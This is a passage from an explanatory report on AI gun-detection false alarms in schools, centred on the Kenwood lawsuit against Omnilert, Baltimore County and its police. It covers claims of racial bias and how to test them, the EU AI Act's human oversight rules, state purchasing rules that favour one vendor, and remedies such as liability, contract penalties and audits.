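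The students can answer that the officers could have checked. According to WMAR-2 News, the suit alleges that the officers had the picture of Taki Allen with the chips and did not review it before drawing their guns. If so, they were in a similar position to Kim, who could have read the plate at the red light. Simpson reports that one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches. An officer who knew before arriving that the alert came from Omnilert, and knew how often the system was wrong, would have had good reason to ask the dispatcher more questions. Radio recordings and messages from the minutes before 7:23 p.m. should show what the officers knew.

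The other three students may have a better claim than Allen. The picture showed only him holding something, and judges in both appeals cases looked for facts tying the suspicion to the person police stopped. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says police should not detain people simply for being near someone in an alert. Some federal courts have let officers protect themselves by patting down the companions of a person they are arresting, but handcuffing three teenagers and searching their backpacks went further than a pat-down.

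The county is harder to defend than its officers, because a police sergeant had helped cancel the alert. Under federal civil rights law, a local government is liable for its own policies and customs, but not automatically for every employee's mistake. The students would have to show that the county itself was at fault for the sergeant having no way to get word to patrol officers. In San Francisco, the lack of a policy on who checked a match was a main reason the case survived.

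The negligence claim against Omnilert raises issues that courts have barely considered. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*, presents the case as a test of whether vendors must pay for false alarms. The students have to show that Omnilert owed a duty of care to the people in the pictures, who had no contract with it, and that a careful reviewer would not have forwarded this image. Omnilert says the object in it closely resembled a gun. The Baltimore Banner reported that the inspector general described "an unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond the student's fingers near his hip. That description favours the company, but the district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes.

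Omnilert's best argument may be causation. The district had already cancelled the alert, so the company can argue that the principal's later report was a separate cause. The students can reply that a principal opening an old message was a predictable mistake, which the company could have prevented by marking the picture as cancelled.

The students' lawyer also said that the case involves products liability, according to a report by the Baltimore station WBAL that WSVN republished. In many US states, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. Omnilert sells software together with human reviewers, so a court could treat its offering as a product or a service. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service.

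The students want compensation and punitive damages. Maryland generally allows punitive damages only for actual malice, and a principal who overlooked a text message would not meet that test. The complaint also alleges gross negligence, which depends partly on what people knew. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) says that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. They plainly did, since staff were cancelling false alerts every day, but those cancellations may also show that the district's review usually worked.

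The students also want a court order stopping the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or a similar system, until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The county could say it has already retrained staff and accepted the inspector general's recommendations. The students could point to the armed search at Parkville High School a few days after the safety meeting. A judge would have to decide what "adequate" means, and could require a test in which the district cancels an alert and a dispatcher has to find the cancellation.

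Neither the district nor the police would comment on the suit to WMAR-2 News. Omnilert said that what happened to the students "should not have happened" and apologised for the fear they had suffered. It said it would respond to the complaint in court.

### Whether race played a part

All four students are Black. The state inspector general for education investigated complaints that Omnilert's software flagged students of colour more than others, and concluded that it had shown no bias because it considers a moving object, not a person's race or gender. Omnilert cites this finding in its defence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still thinks the software picks out Black people, and told the Banner he also doubted the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The students' lawyer said "Probably not" when asked whether the same failures would have happened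 to white students. AFRO reports that the Randallstown branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Associated Black Charities blamed systemic bias and called for audits of the AI.

The inspector general's reason does not show that the software is unbiased. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with one group, for example if its developers trained it on too few pictures of dark-skinned hands holding phones. Omnilert's software also must find a person before it looks for a gun, so it examines more than the object. But one false alarm can't show that the software is biased, and Davis has offered no data.

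A staged test could settle this part of the dispute. People with lighter and darker skin would carry the same phones, crisp packets and umbrellas past the same cameras in the same light, and testers would count the alerts. If the software flagged 10% of the objects for one group and 20% for the other, about 200 trials with each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test should also include guns, since the software might miss more guns carried by one group. The district could also compare the racial makeup of students in its past false alerts with that of each school, though some students spend much more time in front of cameras than others.

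Omnilert's reviewers could have been biased even if the software was not, because they see the person. The company could take old false alerts, digitally change the skin tone in half the copies, and mix them into reviewers' normal work. If reviewers confirmed the darker versions more often, skin tone would be the only explanation, provided the editing changed nothing else.

The families' claim about the principal and the police is the hardest to test. Fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's alerts led staff to notify police, or fewer than 44 a year at 12 alerts a day. That is probably too few to show a pattern in how people treat Black and white students, so researchers would need records from many districts using the same software. The records would have to show what each picture looked like, whether somebody had cancelled the alert, who called the police and whether officers drew guns. At Kenwood,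 evidence could come from how the principal handled earlier alerts involving white students, if there were any.

The students could win without proving bias. A stop without enough evidence is unlawful whatever the officers' motives, and negligence does not require prejudice. Bias matters more to the choice of remedy, since retraining staff on cancellations would not fix software that makes more mistakes on people with darker skin.

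The Innocence Project's brief argues that police have disproportionately installed ShotSpotter in communities of colour, which risks worsening racial profiling. Even if the sensors were equally error-prone everywhere, residents of those neighbourhoods would meet more officers responding to false alerts. Baltimore County has Omnilert in all its schools, so uneven placement is a weaker explanation for any such disparity there.

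### Europe's human oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few laws mention.

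Other articles cover gaps that have caused trouble in the United States. A company must state its system's accuracy in the instructions. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Baltimore County would find it much harder to explain its missing attendance records under such a rule.

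The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls and dispatching or prioritizing police, firefighters or medical help, but it does not mention gun detection. Whether a gun detector counts as high-risk therefore depends mostly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines using the company's instructions and sales material.

A system that puts gunfire alerts directly into the police dispatch queue fits the description well, and a camera product whose seller advertises that it sends police probably does too. Software that only shows a picture to a school's own security office fits less well. A vendor could also rely on an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. That exception would be hard to apply to the Kenwood system, because its alert led to the stop even after people had correctly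 overruled it.

Article 14 would have helped less at Kenwood than it may seem to, because the reviewers there understood the picture, resisted automation bias and overrode the software. The article doesn't expressly require anyone to pass the override on to everybody who has already seen the alert. The Act does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, which a gun detector doesn't do.

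These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline. A European school that buys a gun detector in 2026 or 2027 should therefore write the accuracy, training and record-keeping duties into the contract. Once the rules apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

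### Laws that favour one vendor

Jacobs reports that in several US states where ZeroEyes has registered lobbyists, legislators have passed purchasing rules that effectively make it the only approved vendor. Kansas lawmakers drew up such rules in 2024 for $5 million in school grants, the Associated Press reported at the time. Only ZeroEyes met all the conditions, which required the software to have a patent, a federal anti-terrorism designation and customers in at least 30 states, and to recognise hundreds of types of firearm.

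A state has good reasons to set minimum standards, since most school districts can't test software themselves. But the number of states where a product is on sale reflects how well the company sells it, and a patent shows only that an invention is new. The federal designation limits what a company owes after a terrorist attack. None of these conditions would have shown a Kansas school how many false alarms to expect or whether the software could distinguish a clarinet from a rifle.

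Such rules also weaken the buyer's position when something goes wrong. A district that can spend its grant on only one product can't credibly threaten to switch vendors, so it has little chance of negotiating penalties or access to data. A better rule would let any vendor qualify by passing the same staged test, with published results for false alarms and missed guns.

The proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act would require companies to assess the civil rights risks of their systems. In a case like Kenwood, before the district switched the system on, Omnilert would have had to study how false alerts could harm students. But the proposal covers private companies, and schools and police made most of the mistakes after the alert arrived. State legislators would have to address those mistakes separately, for instance by requiring dispatchers to check whether an alert is still active.

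### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Compensates people and brings hidden records into court | Slow, and most people never sue |
| Contract penalties | A buyer can start with its next contract | Reward whatever the formula measures |
| Disclosure | Lets buyers and parents compare systems | Does little if there is only one vendor |
| Independent audit | Checks what neither side wants to publish | Auditors often can't enforce their advice |
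| Limits on direct dispatch | Prevent some armed stops from happening | Can delay help in a real attack |

Liability is the only one of these that compensates the person who was harmed. A lawsuit can also force the release of evidence, such as the Kenwood image that Omnilert will not release voluntarily. But the students sued 13 months after the stop, with help from a civil rights organisation and two law firms. Someone whom police searched for two minutes and let go would rarely get that help.

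Court rulings could also lead vendors to reduce one kind of error by making more of the other. Omnilert faces one suit over a false alarm at Kenwood and another over a gun its software did not report at Antioch High School in Nashville. Vendors that had to pay only for misses would protect themselves by forwarding every doubtful picture, while those that had to pay only for false alarms would dismiss more real guns. Judges who rule on one kind of error at a time may not notice that they are making the other more common. A vendor could also avoid this pressure through a contract that makes the school district pay any damages, so districts should look for such a clause before signing.

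Contracts can use penalties to balance the two errors. Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert is worth $2.6 million over three years and ends in 2027, the Banner reported. That is about $867,000 a year, or roughly $200 for each false alert if the figure of 12 a day is right. If the next contract deducted $50 for each false alert the company forwarded, Omnilert would lose about $219,000 a year, a quarter of its fee, unless its reviewers improved.

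Reviewers could avoid that deduction by dismissing everything, so the contract would also need a larger deduction for each planted gun they miss. At $5,000 per missed gun, reviewers would save money by forwarding any picture with more than about a 1% chance of showing a gun. The district can change that percentage by changing either deduction, and its school board could vote on it in public. The weakness is enforcement, because a district that has praised its system may not want to collect the deductions.

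Disclosure costs less than any other remedy, and US regulators already have some power over advertising. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and office objects to "diminish false positives". Evolv's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to have reliable evidence for claims of that kind. The settlement binds only Evolv, but a state could require the same evidence from every company that sells to its schools. Publishing error rates would help most where buyers can choose among several products.

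An independent auditor can look at records a vendor and its customer would both prefer to keep private. But auditors can only examine records that exist, and they often can't make anyone act on their findings. Maryland's inspector general received no attendance logs, and New York's police renewed ShotSpotter without the fuller evaluation the auditors had asked for. A law could fix this by stopping payments until the agency has answered the audit in public.

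Limits on direct dispatch take effect before anyone gets hurt. Without a new law or lawsuit, a police chief could order dispatchers not to send armed officers to a camera alert until the person in charge of the alert has confirmed it, unless the picture shows an attack. WMAR-2 News reports that, according to the inspector general, the Baltimore County schools lose control over alert notifications once police become involved, so the rule has to bind the police as well as the school.

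The rule would delay help for people in a real attack that began with an ambiguous picture, though an officer who set off during the check would lose little time. A district could adopt the rule immediately and keep the other remedies for whatever the rule fails to prevent.
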